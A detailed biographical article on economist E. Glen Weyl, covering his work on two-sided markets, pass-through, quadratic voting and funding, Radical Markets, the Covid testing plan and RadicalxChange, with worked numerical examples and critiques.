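# E. Glen Weyl: career, collaborators and main works

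## Education, academic posts and career at Microsoft

E. Glen Weyl is an American economist at Microsoft Research. He is best known for quadratic voting, in which a voter spends n² credits to cast n votes on an issue, and for the book *Radical Markets* (2018), which he wrote with the law professor Eric Posner. More recently he has worked with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, on technology that helps people cooperate across social differences.

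Much of this work belongs to mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules under which self-interested people produce a chosen collective result. A standard example is the sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A bidder who values a painting at $500 gains nothing by bidding less, since her bid does not set the price she pays. It is therefore in every bidder's interest to bid honestly, and the painting goes to whoever values it most.

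### Princeton, Harvard and Chicago

Weyl graduated from Princeton as valedictorian in 2007. By then he had finished all the coursework and exams for a doctorate in economics, according to Princeton University's *Valedictorian capitalizes on time at Princeton*. He had arrived undecided between physics, politics and finance. He told Pacific Standard magazine, for its profile *The 30 Top Thinkers Under 30*, that he pointed out a mistake on a statistics exam in his first year, and the professor, Elie Tamer, suggested that he try a graduate economics class. There he met José Scheinkman, whom he calls "the most important mentor of my life". After Weyl spent a summer at a hedge fund where his boss told him not to ask what service the firm provided, Scheinkman told him that an economist's job was to ask exactly that.

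He received his PhD in 2008, with a dissertation titled "Essays on Industrial Organization and Economic Methodology". From 2008 to 2011 he was a Junior Fellow at the Harvard Society of Fellows, which supports young scholars for three years. His 2011 curriculum vitae also lists repeated research visits to the Toulouse School of Economics. He then spent three years as an assistant professor at the University of Chicago. Foresight Institute's *Glen Weyl* gives his title there as "Assistant Professor of Economics and Law", but other biographies mention no law appointment.

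### Two-sided markets

His undergraduate thesis was about two-sided markets, in which a firm serves two groups and must set a price for each. A credit card company, for example, charges both the shoppers who carry its card and the shops that accept it. Weyl had begun studying the card industry in 2006 as an intern in the antitrust division of the US Department of Justice. The thesis drew unusual attention for undergraduate work. Jean Tirole, who had pioneered the theory of these markets, invited him to present it in Toulouse, and Gary Becker invited him to a Chicago workshop where no undergraduate had spoken before. The Nobel laureate James Heckman wrote to Scheinkman that it "surpassed the work of world leaders on this problem". Princeton University collected this praise for a commencement profile, so it should be read with some caution. Weyl's *A Price Theory of Multi-sided Platforms*,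 which came out of the research that followed, was published in 2010 in the *American Economic Review*, one of the leading economics journals.

*A Price Theory of Multi-Sided Platforms* deals first with an old difficulty about getting a platform started. Platforms depend on increasing returns, meaning that people achieve more together than they could separately in total. Two separate telephone networks of ten people each allow a total of 90 pairings, while a single network of all twenty people allows 190. But nobody wants to be the first to join an empty network. In the 2009 draft, Weyl gives a case in which each user gains 1 if everybody on the other side takes part, and the price of joining is one half. Each user is better off by a half if everyone joins, but someone who joins alone loses a half. Full participation and an empty network can both persist, so a theory built on prices alone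 cannot predict which will occur.

Weyl's answer is an "insulating tariff", a price to one group that falls when fewer of the other group join, by just enough that the intended number still signs up. Card companies come close to this when they charge per transaction, because users then pay nothing if the network goes unused. With such a tariff, an economist can treat the platform as choosing how many users it wants on each side and work out the prices afterwards, which makes the mathematics much simpler. Weyl credits the idea of working with numbers of users to the economist Jeremy Bulow, and admits in a footnote that he ignored Bulow's advice and wasted months on the other approach.

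An example shows why a platform may charge one group less than cost. Suppose a newspaper spends $2.00 to produce and deliver each copy. It has no readers at a price of $3.00, and each $1 cut in price adds 1,000 readers. Without advertising, its best price is $2.50, at which it sells 500 copies and makes a profit of $250. Now suppose advertisers will pay $1.50 for each reader. The paper makes $1,000 if it keeps its price at $2.50, and $1,500 if it sells at cost, because it gains readers. Its best price is $1.75, at which it has 1,250 readers, loses 25 cents on each copy, collects $1,875 from advertisers and makes a profit of $1,562.50.

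The general rule, with the advertising side held fixed, is:

price to readers = cost of serving a reader − what the platform can collect from advertisers for one more reader + markup from market power

In the example this is $2.00 − $1.50 + $1.25 = $1.75. The markup depends on how readily readers leave when the price rises. Here it is 1,250 readers divided by the 1,000 who would leave per extra dollar, or $1.25.

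Tirole and Jean-Charles Rochet had derived pricing rules of this kind before Weyl did. Weyl's contribution was to show which users' preferences a platform takes into account and which it neglects. Suppose an extra reader is worth $2.00 to the advertisers together, but the newspaper collects only $1.50 because it must set a single ad rate low enough to keep its least enthusiastic advertiser. A planner would subtract the full $2.00 benefit from the $2.00 cost and give the paper away. The newspaper subtracts only $1.50, so it charges readers more. Weyl calls this the Spence distortion, after Michael Spence, who argued in 1975 that a monopolist chooses quality to suit the customer who is close to leaving, at the expense of loyal customers.

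The direction of the distortion depends on how users differ. In Weyl's account of American Express, the most loyal cardholders are those who most want shops to accept the card. The company undervalues this preference, so it recruits too few shops and charges those shops too much. Loyal newspaper readers pay for the articles and dislike the advertisements more than casual readers do, so the paper may carry too many ads and sell them too cheaply. A regulator who applied the credit card model to newspapers could therefore push ad rates in the wrong direction. Weyl acknowledged having no empirical evidence for either account, and he cited research suggesting that readers do not dislike advertising.

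Economists took the paper seriously. David Evans, a specialist in platform businesses, wrote for Competition Policy International that with Weyl's work "we have moved on to Two-Sided Markets 2.0". However, in *A Price Theory of Multi-sided Platforms: Comment*, published in the same journal, Tan and Wright (2018) pointed out that Weyl had misstated his key formulas comparing private and socially optimal prices. The formulas describe the platform's incentive to change a price slightly, which can be very different from the total gap between the actual and the ideal price. The newspaper example has the same weakness, because the $2.00 benefit to advertisers from one more reader holds for a paper with 1,250 readers and might be different for a free paper, which would have 3,000. The correction does not affect Weyl's account of whose preferences a platform neglects, but it means that a regulator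 could not use the original formulas to calculate how far a price is from the ideal one.

Weyl's other widely used early paper concerns pass-through, the share of a tax or cost increase that ends up in the price. Weyl and Fabinger (2013), in *Pass-Through as an Economic Tool*, extended five principles about who bears a tax from perfectly competitive markets to markets where firms have some power over price. For the newspaper, a tax of 10 cents a copy would raise the best price from $1.75 to $1.80, a pass-through of one half. Under perfect competition, readers and sellers would then share the burden equally. The monopoly newspaper loses nearly the whole 10 cents per copy, because its margin shrinks by 5 cents and it also loses 50 readers, each of whom had brought in $1.25. An economist who can measure pass-through can therefore work out how gains and losses divide without a full model of the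 industry. This paper also needed correction, because Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2021), in *Pass-Through as an Economic Tool: On Exogenous Competition, Social Incidence, and Price Discrimination*, found that the formulas for the effects of added competition, and of charging different groups different prices, hold only in special cases, such as linear demand.

### Microsoft and the visiting posts

In July 2014 Weyl went on leave from Chicago to join Microsoft Research. He told Pacific Standard that the job offered complete academic freedom, no teaching and access to the company's data, and that he hoped to become a professor at Princeton after two years. He has worked at Microsoft ever since.

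His LinkedIn record lists him as a researcher until September 2019, in the Office of the Chief Technology Officer until October 2022, and as a research lead after that. Biographies differ on where he worked during the first period. In 2016 the Becker Friedman Institute, an economics institute at Chicago, listed him at Microsoft's New England laboratory, while the Wharton Nation Brand Conference's *E. Glen Weyl* places him in New York. Both are probably right for their dates, since Santander, the bank, says he spent five years across the two laboratories. His title also varies between senior researcher, principal researcher and senior principal researcher, which promotions would explain.

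Weyl was a part-time Visiting Senior Research Scholar and Lecturer at Yale from July 2016 to June 2018, attached to the economics department and the law school. He taught "Designing the Digital Economy", a joint course in economics and computer science. By 2019 he was teaching a course on *Radical Markets* as a visitor at Princeton, according to a conference biography titled *Glen Weyl*. An older biography from Microsoft Research says that he "taught economics at the University of Chicago, Yale, Princeton and Harvard", but of the four, only Chicago employed him as a professor.

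Weyl was Political Economist and Social Technologist at Microsoft's Office of the Chief Technology Officer. The company abbreviated the office and title together as OCTOPEST. According to the University of British Columbia's *Glen Weyl*, he advised senior leaders on macroeconomics, geopolitics and the future of technology, and reported to Fatima Kardar, who worked under the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. He also led technical strategy on Web3, online services built on blockchains. Outside the company, he chaired the RadicalxChange Foundation, which he had founded in 2018.

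### The Covid-19 task force

In spring 2020 Weyl and the political theorist Danielle Allen brought together a task force on the pandemic at Harvard's Edmond J. Safra Center for Ethics, which Allen directed. Weyl was co-chair and technical lead. In an interview with the Niskanen Center (2022), a Washington think tank, he said that Allen was the public leader and wrote most of the documents.

On April 20, 2020, the group published *Roadmap to Pandemic Resilience* (Allen, Block and colleagues, 2020), which proposed replacing stay-at-home orders with testing, contact tracing and "supported isolation". Health workers would test people with symptoms or likely exposure, trace their contacts, and test those contacts even if they felt well. Only people who tested positive would have to isolate, and they would receive job protection, material support and health care. Allen, Block and colleagues insisted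 on testing contacts without symptoms because they estimated that symptomless carriers made up 20 to 40 percent of cases.

The plan called for 5 million tests a day by early June and 20 million by late July, when the country was managing about 100,000. The authors estimated the cost at $50 billion to $300 billion over two years, compared with $100 billion to $350 billion for every month of continued lockdown. A federal Pandemic Testing Board would secure the supplies. On the day of publication, Weyl explained in Conversations with Tyler's *Glen Weyl on Fighting COVID-19 and the Role of the Academic Expert* (2020) that the board was needed because manufacturers had no clear sign that anyone would buy tests in such numbers, so they would not pay to convert their factories.

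His host, the economist Tyler Cowen, doubted that Americans would trust such a scheme enough to take the tests. Weyl agreed that trust in the federal government was low and wanted states, localities and respected employers to run the programme. He conceded that he had not worked out how generous the support should be. If it were too small, people would avoid isolation, and if it were too large, some might try to catch the disease to qualify.

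The Trump administration did not adopt the plan. Allen and Weyl recall in *Failing the COVID Test* (2022) that the case for a testing board reached the president's desk on April 17 and that his advisers showed interest for about ten days. On April 27 the administration and Joe Biden's campaign both released plans to expand testing, and the White House then stopped engaging. Allen and Weyl blame electoral politics on both sides, including the Biden campaign's habit of endorsing good ideas before the president could claim them.

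They also blame wealthy institutions for looking after themselves. Disease control is a public good, and it is short of money because many people benefit from it whether or not they pay. Harvard and the National Basketball Association paid for their own testing, and an association of leading universities declined the task force's request to back a national programme.

Allen and Weyl estimate that if the United States had matched Australia's success, it would have had roughly 12,000 Covid deaths in 2020 instead of some 350,000. The lower figure is Australia's toll scaled up by population. It is hard to accept as a forecast of what the plan would have achieved because, as they note, the virus had spread much further in the United States before lockdowns began, and Americans had little experience of contact tracing and little trust in the institutions that would carry it out.

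### The Plural Technology Collaboratory

Weyl returned to Microsoft Research in October 2022 to lead a group first called the Decentralized Social Technology Collaboratory. The company later relaunched it as the Plural Technology Collaboratory. Weyl, Jain and colleagues gave the arrival of AI models such as GPT-4 as the reason in their announcement, *Introducing the Plural Technology Collaboratory*. The group began in the Special Projects division and now belongs to the Microsoft Research Catalyst Lab, according to Microsoft Research's *Plural Technology Collaboratory*. In 2026 Microsoft Research's *E. Glen Weyl* still lists him as founder and research lead, while his July 2026 byline in the magazine Noema says he "founded and helps lead" the group. He also chairs the Plurality Institute, a research network that he co-founded.

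## Radical Markets with Eric Posner, and Weyl's later criticism of it

Weyl developed quadratic voting at Chicago, where Eric Posner taught law. *Quadratic voting and the public good*, by Posner and Weyl, dates his first proposal of it to 2012. It is meant to prevent the tyranny of the majority, in which many people who care slightly about a question outvote a few who care a great deal. Speaking to Pacific Standard, Weyl argued that gay Californians could have used it to defeat Proposition 8, the 2008 ballot measure that banned same-sex marriage in the state, because the question mattered far more to them than to everyone else.

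Democracies already have ways of protecting minorities, such as supermajority rules and rights that judges enforce. In *Voting Squared*, Posner and Weyl (2015) argued that these protections work badly and often cause gridlock or corruption.

### Why the cost is squared

Suppose nine people vote on a measure. Seven oppose it with intensity 1 and two favour it with intensity 4. Under ordinary voting the measure fails by 7 to 2, although the supporters would gain 8 in total and the opponents would lose 7. Under the quadratic rule, each opponent buys 1 vote for 1 credit and each supporter buys 4 votes for 16 credits, so the measure passes by 8 to 7. The supporters have spent 32 credits and the opponents 7, which leaves the opponents more for questions that matter more to them.

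The example depends on people buying votes in proportion to how much they care. An extra vote helps a voter only if it changes the result, so its value to her is her intensity multiplied by the chance that it will be decisive. Its price rises as she buys more. The first vote costs 1 credit, the second costs 3 more, the third 5 and the fourth 7. If votes can come in fractions, the price of a little more voting power is twice the number of votes she already has. She stops buying when value and price are equal:

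chance of being decisive × intensity = 2 × number of votes

If all voters think they have the same chance of deciding the result, they buy votes in proportion to how strongly they care about the outcome. The side with more at stake in total then wins.

Lalley and Weyl (2018) proved in *Quadratic Voting* that only a squared cost has this property. If the cost were the cube of the number of votes, purchases would rise with the square root of intensity. Each supporter in the example would then buy twice as many votes as an opponent, and the measure would fail by 7 to 4. If the cost rose with the power 1.5, purchases would rise with the square of intensity, and the supporters would win by 32 to 7. They would also beat nine opponents by 32 to 9, which would be wrong because the opponents would lose 9 and the supporters would gain only 8. As the power falls towards 1, the voter with the most intense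 preference decides everything, while a very large power leads everybody to buy one vote, as in ordinary majority rule.

Other economists had used squared prices before Weyl. Theodore Groves and John Ledyard proposed them in 1977 for deciding how much of a public good to provide, and Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser developed the idea in 1980. Weyl applied it to yes-or-no decisions.

The assumption that everyone has the same chance of being decisive is not strictly true. *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (Lalley and Weyl, 2014) analyses quadratic voting without it. Suppose most people in a large group favour a measure. A typical voter has little influence and buys only a small fraction of a vote. But if all the supporters bought too little, one fierce opponent could overturn the result. Lalley and Weyl showed that the supporters buy just enough to deter all but the most extreme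 opponents. As the group grows, the chance that it contains such an extremist shrinks roughly in proportion to its size, and the expected loss from bad decisions shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes that voters calculate their own interest and that the intensity of one person's preferences is unrelated to anyone else's. Weyl later came to see treating people as isolated in this way as the main weakness of his work with Posner.

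Tyler Cowen supported same-sex marriage, but he feared the intense preferences of minorities in general, and he asked whether Posner and Weyl would ever have opened with the anti-abortion movement as their example. Posner replied on his blog, in *Quadratic voting*, that minorities who always lose already turn to strikes, boycotts and civil disobedience, and that buying votes would be less disruptive. On whether the rule would make moderate people more extreme, he said there were no good theories of how preferences change. This leaves Cowen's concern open, because the rule measures how strongly people feel and takes no account of what they want to do to others.

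Posner and Weyl first proposed that voters pay for votes with money, which the organisers would return in equal shares. Critics objected that this would favour the rich. Posner disagreed, but later versions mostly give each voter an equal budget of "voice credits" that can be used only for voting.

### Collective Decision Engines

In *Democracy2*, a talk from his Chicago years, Weyl said that he and his collaborators had formed a start-up, Collective Decision Engines, to develop "software and culture around the idea". One collaborator was the game designer Kevin Slavin. A patent application by Quarfoot, Posner, Slavin and Weyl, *System and Method for Quadratic, Near-Quadratic, and Convex Voting*, appeared under the company's name in October 2016. It describes a screen that gives respondents a budget and helps them picture how the price of votes rises.

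The company aimed this software at opinion polls and market research. Most surveys use the Likert scale, on which people mark how strongly they agree or disagree with a statement. This lets them say they feel "very strongly" about everything. *Quadratic voting in the wild* (Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues, 2017) reports a February 2016 test of the Likert scale and quadratic voting on American registered voters. The survey covered ten policies, including gun background checks, abortion and equal pay. About 1,100 people completed the Likert version, about 1,050 completed a version in which they divided 100 credits among the policies under the quadratic rule, and a third group completed both.

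Quadratic voters took 132 seconds on average, compared with 102 for the Likert group, and revised their answers five times instead of once. Sixty-five percent of them finished, compared with 68 percent of the Likert group. Their answers also clustered less at the extremes. On equal pay for women, Likert answers clustered at the supportive end, while quadratic votes were spread more evenly around the middle. Quarfoot and colleagues, who included Slavin, took this as a sign that people were weighing one issue against another. The extra revisions support that reading. The shift away from extreme answers is weaker evidence, because extreme answers use up more of the budget whatever people think.

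### The five proposals

In *Radical Markets*, Posner and Weyl argued that market power, the ability of a company or person to move prices in their own favour, causes both inequality and slow growth. To remedy this, they wanted to make existing markets more competitive and create markets where none exist. They made five proposals, including quadratic voting for politics.

The most drastic proposal in *Radical Markets* is the common ownership self-assessed tax, or COST. Under it, owners list a price for each of their possessions in a public register, pay a yearly tax on that price, and must sell to anyone who offers it. Arnold Harberger had proposed the tax earlier, as the legal theorist Hanoch Dagan notes in *Why Markets?* (2019), his review of the book.

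Suppose the tax is 5 percent a year, and a plot of land is worth $100,000 to its owner and $150,000 to a developer. Under ordinary ownership, the owner can hold out for $160,000 at no cost, and the sale may fail. Under COST, declaring a price of $160,000 costs her $8,000 a year in tax, while declaring $100,000 costs $5,000. Declaring $20,000 costs only $1,000, but she must then sell to anybody who offers that price. Declaring her true value is best for her when the tax rate equals the yearly chance that somebody would buy at that price. If both are 5 percent, adding a dollar to the declared price costs her 5 cents in tax and brings in 5 cents on average.

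The tax weakens the incentive to invest in property, because an owner who improves her land must declare a higher price and pay more tax, or risk losing the improvement to a buyer. Posner and Weyl therefore wanted a rate that would balance this incentive against the easy transfer of property. They expected that giving the revenue to the public would reduce inequality.

Posner and Weyl propose letting ordinary citizens of rich countries sponsor migrant workers, so that citizens share in the gains from migration. They would also let institutional investors, such as the funds that manage pensions, invest across industries but bar them from holding shares in several competitors within one industry. A fund that owns large stakes in every major airline, for example, gains little when one airline cuts fares to take passengers from another.

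The last proposal is data as labor. People who use online services produce data that companies need to train AI systems, and they usually receive a free service in return. *Should We Treat Data as Labor?*, a 2018 paper by Weyl, the virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier and three co-authors, argues that companies treat data as capital that they collect by watching people. This gives users little reason to provide better data, sends most of the gains to the companies, and adds to fears that AI will leave people without work. If data counted as labor, people could ask for pay. But a single user has almost no bargaining power against a large platform, so Weyl and his co-authors looked to competition, regulation and a data labor movement that could bargain on users' behalf.

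### Quadratic voting in practice

Of the five ideas, quadratic voting has had the clearest trial in government. Each year Colorado's budget committee leaves a little money for programmes that lawmakers propose in separate bills. In 2019 it left $40 million out of about $30.5 billion, and more than 100 bills costing over $120 million competed for it. The year before, each Democrat in the state House received 15 votes to give to 15 bills. Representative Chris Hansen told The Colorado Sun (2019) that this produced a "big blob" of bills with similar totals. A mutual friend introduced him to Weyl.

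In spring 2019, 41 House Democrats each received 100 tokens to spend on 107 bills, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *A New Way of Voting That Makes Zealotry Expensive*. Putting all 100 tokens on one bill would have given it 10 votes, but nobody did this. A bill on equal pay for women won by a wide margin. Hansen said the caucus got "a better signal with less noise", although he thought many of the same bills would have received money under any method.

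The results were advisory, and party leaders funded some low-ranking bills, including a new system for collecting sales tax. Bills to legalise sports betting and to end taxpayer refunds also received few votes. Hansen said this was because lawmakers expected them to pass and saved their tokens. How many votes a person buys depends on how likely her votes are to decide the outcome as well as on how much she cares, so a low total can mean either that a bill is unimportant or that it is certain to pass. The state Senate ranked its bills instead, and its appropriations chair, Rachel Zenzinger, found ranking "more straightforward".

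Quadratic voting spread. *Quadratic Voting in Colorado*, published by RadicalxChange, the foundation that Weyl started, describes how a task force of ten public and private agencies used the method in 2020 to choose among 19 proposals on behavioural health. A new state agency received the strongest support, and the governor endorsed it. Democrats in both chambers used quadratic voting in 2021, and Senate Republicans joined them in 2022.

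In the legislature's version of quadratic voting, each lawmaker voted alone through a private link, and RadicalxChange added up the votes and deleted the individual ballots. In its *Order re: Determination of Questions of Law* (2024), the Denver District Court held that quadratic voting was lawful and useful in itself, but that this use of it amounted to a secret ballot and broke the state's open meetings law. The court barred the legislature from using it without full transparency. Goodland reported in *The votes are in and here's what Colorado lawmakers want to spend money on* that Democrats adopted a different process that spring. Hansen had valued secrecy because it let members vote for what they wanted without political pressure. With public ballots, voters could see what their representatives care about, but party leaders and lobbyists could also check whether a member had voted as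 they asked.

Taiwan's government has used the method in its Presidential Hackathon, a contest for ideas to improve public services, according to Envisioning's *Quadratic Voting Protocols*.

None of these trials shows whether quadratic voting leads to better decisions, since nobody knows what the participants would have gained under another rule. A study of four initiatives prepared for California's 2016 ballot comes closer to showing this. Casella (2019), working with Luis Sanchez, surveyed Californians about how much each initiative mattered to them and used the answers to simulate thousands of elections under majority rule, quadratic voting and storable votes, which let people save votes from one question for another. Quadratic voting gave the highest average benefit. But when the majority had more at stake, minorities won more often under quadratic voting than under storable votes, which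 is the opposite of the error Weyl set out to correct.

### Dagan's objection

Dagan was willing to assume that the proposals would make people better off on average, but he objected to treating this as the final aim of a market. In his view, markets are valuable because they help people run their own lives, and for that a person needs some things, such as a home, that others cannot take from her by offering enough money. An owner who can refuse to sell can make plans that take years. Dagan wrote that independence "is the authority to hold out", an authority that COST would remove.

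Dagan was most alarmed by the book's speculation about extending COST to work. People would declare a price for their time, pay tax on it, and have to work for any employer who offered that price. A surgeon who wanted a quieter life would have to declare a high wage and pay more tax. Posner and Weyl denied that this would be a form of slavery and pointed out that poor people already have little choice about their work. Dagan replied that poverty is a reason to guarantee everyone a decent minimum, not to take away anyone's right to decide what to do next. He also objected that quadratic voting counts how strongly citizens feel, while democratic politics depends on their giving one another reasons.

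Zoë Hitzig, then a doctoral student in economics at Harvard, and Weyl replied in *A Crossroads, Not an Island*. They denied that the book rests on the view that only welfare matters. They described welfare as a simplifying assumption that economists use because it makes it possible to analyse new ideas, and said that the book had rejected the speculative extensions. They argued that a homeowner loses a little freedom, since she must pay extra for complete security, while everyone else gains a share of the tax and the freedom to buy the house. They gave the example of a feudal society, where COST would let landless serfs buy parts of their lords' estates.

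The feudal case shows that strong property rights can reduce freedom overall, but it is a weaker answer to Dagan's objection about ordinary homes. He thinks that control over one's own home differs in kind from a chance to buy somebody else's, so adding up the two does not settle the question. The cost of security may also be substantial, because a poor owner who is deeply attached to her house would have to declare a price far above its market value and pay tax on all of it.

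Hitzig and Weyl devoted most of their reply to another question, what makes somebody an individual. They rejected the ideal of a person who depends on nobody, which they thought attracted Dagan, though they did not claim that he held it. They argued that people become distinctive through the particular mix of communities they belong to. By that standard they criticized the book themselves, because its plans for migration and data dealt mainly with individuals and its method of sharing COST revenue had little to do with real communities.

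### "Why I Am not a Market Radical"

Weyl developed these concessions into a much harsher criticism in December 2020. In *Why I Am not a Market Radical*, Weyl (2020) wrote that *Radical Markets* treats society as isolated individuals with a state above them, and leaves out almost everything in between, such as families, workplaces, cities and religions.

Weyl traced the problem to the mathematics. Economists who work on mechanism design usually assume that each person cares only about the outcome of the decision and how much money, or how many credits, they have left. This assumption, called quasi-linear utility, is a reasonable approximation when most goods benefit one person at a time. But *Radical Markets* is largely about increasing returns, and people who share what they create together also care about what the others have. Weyl's example is an auction for a work of art with four bidders: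 two colleagues who would hang it in the same office, a public gallery to which they both donate, and the government of a developing country that wants the work returned. Each colleague loses little if the other or the gallery wins, so the foreign government is not competing on equal terms.

Quadratic voting has the same weakness. One person who spends 16 credits gets 4 votes. If she persuades three close friends to split the 16 credits with her, each spends 4 and together they get 8 votes. The extra votes are justified when four strangers each have a separate stake in the question, but not when friends are acting on one person's concern. Weyl thought that romantic partners, colleagues or members of the same religion should almost always count as something between one voter and several. He expected tight cliques to dominate unless the system was adjusted.

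Earlier, in *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting*, Weyl (2015) had found that collusion did little damage in plausible cases. By 2020 he no longer saw collusion as an occasional abuse, because the cooperation that quadratic voting is supposed to encourage produces the same behaviour. The essay proposes that future rules take account of people's relationships, but it gives no formula for doing so. Such a rule would also need reliable information about who is close to whom, and people would have a reason to hide ties that reduced their voting power.

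Weyl criticised the other four proposals too. He now thought communities should receive much of the revenue from COST and spend it on public goods, since these give property much of its value. Citizens who sponsored migrants would depend on companies to find and vet the migrants, and those companies might keep most of the gains. The chapter on investors overlooked what trade unions can do about market power. The chapter on data concentrated on payment and neglected privacy and misinformation. It also treated data as something an individual can own, although most data concerns several people. A genetic test, for example, also reveals facts about the relatives of the person who takes it.

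Weyl still regarded many of the book's ideas as "fundamental advances in social technology" and supported experiments with them. He thought that capitalism and state control suffered even more from the faults he had described. He wrote partly to restrain enthusiasts, especially in technology and the effective altruism movement, who might try to impose the ideas from above. He singled out Taiwan for using them most thoughtfully. He said he knew of no large-scale harm from their use so far, though many of the applications had been small or, as in Colorado, only advisory.

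## RadicalxChange and the work with Vitalik Buterin

Some of the keenest readers of *Radical Markets* were people who build blockchains. A blockchain is a public record that many computers keep jointly, so no single company controls it. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, wrote about the book on his blog in April 2018. According to CoinDesk's *Ethereum's New Radical*, he said he loved the vision, so he would try to argue against it. He worried the proposals would demand too much thought from ordinary users, and that some of them would not survive the scams common in cryptocurrency. In May he and Weyl published a manifesto, "Liberation through Radical Decentralization".

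Weyl thought Ethereum's designers had worked out elaborate rules for private property but none for democracy. He told CoinDesk that property without democracy was "incredibly dark and scary".

He founded RadicalxChange the same year. In Breaker's *Vitalik Buterin Hopes This Man's Ideas Can Break America's Political Logjam* (2019), he recalled giving seven talks a week from mid-April to mid-July and realising that people interested in the book needed a way to coordinate. He and Buterin came up with the name on Twitter. By the end of September, 40 volunteers were each giving ten or more hours a week, and by January 2019 about 70 clubs had started around the world.

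RadicalxChange is now a nonprofit foundation that builds open-source tools, including its quadratic voting software, and helps governments, arts institutions and online communities try them. Granted AI, a directory that draws on tax filings, lists $210,000 of spending on citizen engagement systems in Colorado and $125,000 on shared ownership of art. In October 2025, the foundation announced that Jess Scully, a former Deputy Lord Mayor of Sydney, had succeeded Matt Prewitt as executive director (RadicalxChange, 2025). Christopher Kulendran Thomas now chairs the board, whose members include Buterin, Audrey Tang and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt. RadicalxChange's *Our Vision* describes the foundation's present work as giving communities practical methods for building consensus, sharing resources and governing themselves. The foundation has also invited supporters to help rewrite its principles.

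### The principles and Weyl's position at Microsoft

The original principles come from the February 2019 essay *What is RadicalxChange?* (Weyl, 2019). Weyl argued that markets handle increasing returns badly, because they either underfund public goods or let a monopoly control them. Democratic states can correct this, but their borders rarely match the group of people a problem affects. A polluted river, for example, may cross three countries. Weyl wanted institutions that would form around a new need as quickly as companies do and answer to the people they serve.

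The essay lists sixteen principles. Communities should share the use and profits of property, roughly in proportion to their need for it and their part in creating it. People should have equal political voice overall, but be free to concentrate it on the communities that matter most to them. Reformers should test new institutions on a small scale and let them gradually replace old ones, because sudden overthrows have usually concentrated power further.

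One principle, "Collaborate with Power to Contain It", is relevant to Weyl's own position, since he criticises concentrated corporate power while working for Microsoft. He argued that reformers have to act through existing institutions, for example by showing companies how to profit from competing harder, campaigning for regulation, or encouraging companies to resist authoritarian governments that want to control information. He thought such collaboration was often worthwhile if it did not give the powerful too much legitimacy in return for the reforms it achieved.

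This is a reason for working at Microsoft, but Weyl himself has to judge whether the condition holds in his case. In an interview with Breaker at Microsoft's New York office, he said he was free to do what he wanted, while making sure he was "adding value to Microsoft in some ways, so my job is tenable". He also compared the platform economy to totalitarianism, because he thought both strip people of their ties to smaller communities. He could evidently criticise the industry in public, but the big platforms named in the interview were Google and Facebook, and Google is one of Microsoft's main competitors.

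### Quadratic funding

In their first research paper together, *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2018), Weyl and Buterin worked with Zoë Hitzig and set out to solve the free-rider problem in paying for public goods. Suppose 100 people use a piece of free software, and each would gain 5 cents from every extra dollar spent on improving it. Each dollar would bring $5 of benefit in total, but a user who gives a dollar gets back only 5 cents, so nobody gives.

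A government could tax everyone and put the spending to a vote, but even with quadratic voting somebody has to draw up the list of projects first. Under quadratic funding, anyone can propose a project, and people give their own money to the projects they value. A sponsor, such as a charity or a government, then adds enough to bring each project's funding to:

funding = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

Here c₁ is the first person's contribution, c₂ the second person's, and so on. If 100 people give $1 each, the square roots add up to 100, so the project receives 100², or $10,000, of which the sponsor pays $9,900. If one person gives $100, the square root is 10, so the project receives 10², or $100, and the sponsor pays nothing.

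With 100 people giving $1 each, a contributor who adds one more cent raises the project's funding by about $1. She benefits from giving more as long as an extra dollar of funding is worth more than a cent to her. When all 100 people have stopped, an extra dollar is worth 1 cent to each of them and $1 to the whole group, so further spending is no longer worthwhile. The result also holds when contributions differ. Each person gives until her benefit from another dollar of funding equals the square root of her contribution divided by the sum of the square roots of all contributions, and these fractions always add up to one.

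The proof assumes that people consider only their own benefit, that they value each project independently of the others, and that each extra dollar does less good than the one before. It also assumes that society has already dealt with inequality, since a rich person can give more than a poor person who cares just as much. Contributors must also ignore the cost of the match. Buterin and colleagues showed that projects can end up with too little money if contributors take into account the taxes they pay to fund it.

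The formula also requires each contributor to be a different person. Someone with $100 can open 100 fake accounts and give $1 from each, and her project will receive $10,000. If she owns the project, she makes $9,900. Buterin and colleagues therefore thought that quadratic funding could not begin without reliable identity checks.

Even without fraud, the sponsor's money may run out. A project with 1,000 contributors of $1 each would need a match of $999,000. The paper therefore proposes that sponsors pay a fixed fraction of the full match. At one tenth, the project with 100 contributors would receive their $100 and another $990. People would then stop giving too early, when an extra dollar of funding was still worth about $10 to the group. With ordinary donations, 100 equal beneficiaries would stop even earlier, when an extra dollar was still worth $100 to the group.

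A smaller match makes fraud less profitable. Buterin and colleagues calculated that at one tenth of the full match, a fraudster would need more than ten fake accounts to make money. They overlooked that the fraudster's project also keeps the donations. Two fake accounts giving $1 each would bring the project $2.20, so even the smallest fraud would make a profit of 20 cents.

Rings of real people are harder to sustain. If 100 members each gave $1 and shared the $1,090 equally, each would get $10.90. A member who secretly gave nothing would cut everyone's share to $10.69 but save $1 himself. The ring could fall apart unless its members trusted or could watch one another. The paper describes this as a paradox for a rule meant to build communities.

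### Results at Gitcoin

The main test of quadratic funding has been at Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform for open-source software and other public goods, which used it to distribute $25,000 in February 2019. Gitcoin runs fixed-length rounds, usually with a matching pool of $50,000 to $200,000, and scales down all the matches to fit it.

Pasquini (2020), in *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements*, studied two funding rounds from late 2020, which lasted 19 and 16 days. In the main categories, the matches due under the formula exceeded the matching pool in less than four days. From then on, a larger match for one project meant less for the others. When the pool grew by 25 percent during one round, donors did not give more, probably because the increase was small compared with the shortfall. Pasquini also found that at least 20 percent of project teams' donations to other projects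 were reciprocated. Some teams may have been trading donations, but developers who know each other's work could also support each other without such an arrangement.

Weyl later worked on a replacement for the quadratic funding formula. In *Fair Decisions through Plurality*, Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025) argued that the formula goes wrong whenever people give for the sake of others. Suppose one project would benefit two people and another only one, but that one person has a hundred friends who donate on her behalf. The formula treats every friend as someone who benefits, so most of the pool goes to her project. Miller and colleagues interviewed eight volunteers who managed Gitcoin rounds. Six said that quadratic funding gave too much to the most popular projects. One manager said that donors had no time to read all the descriptions and chose the names they remembered.

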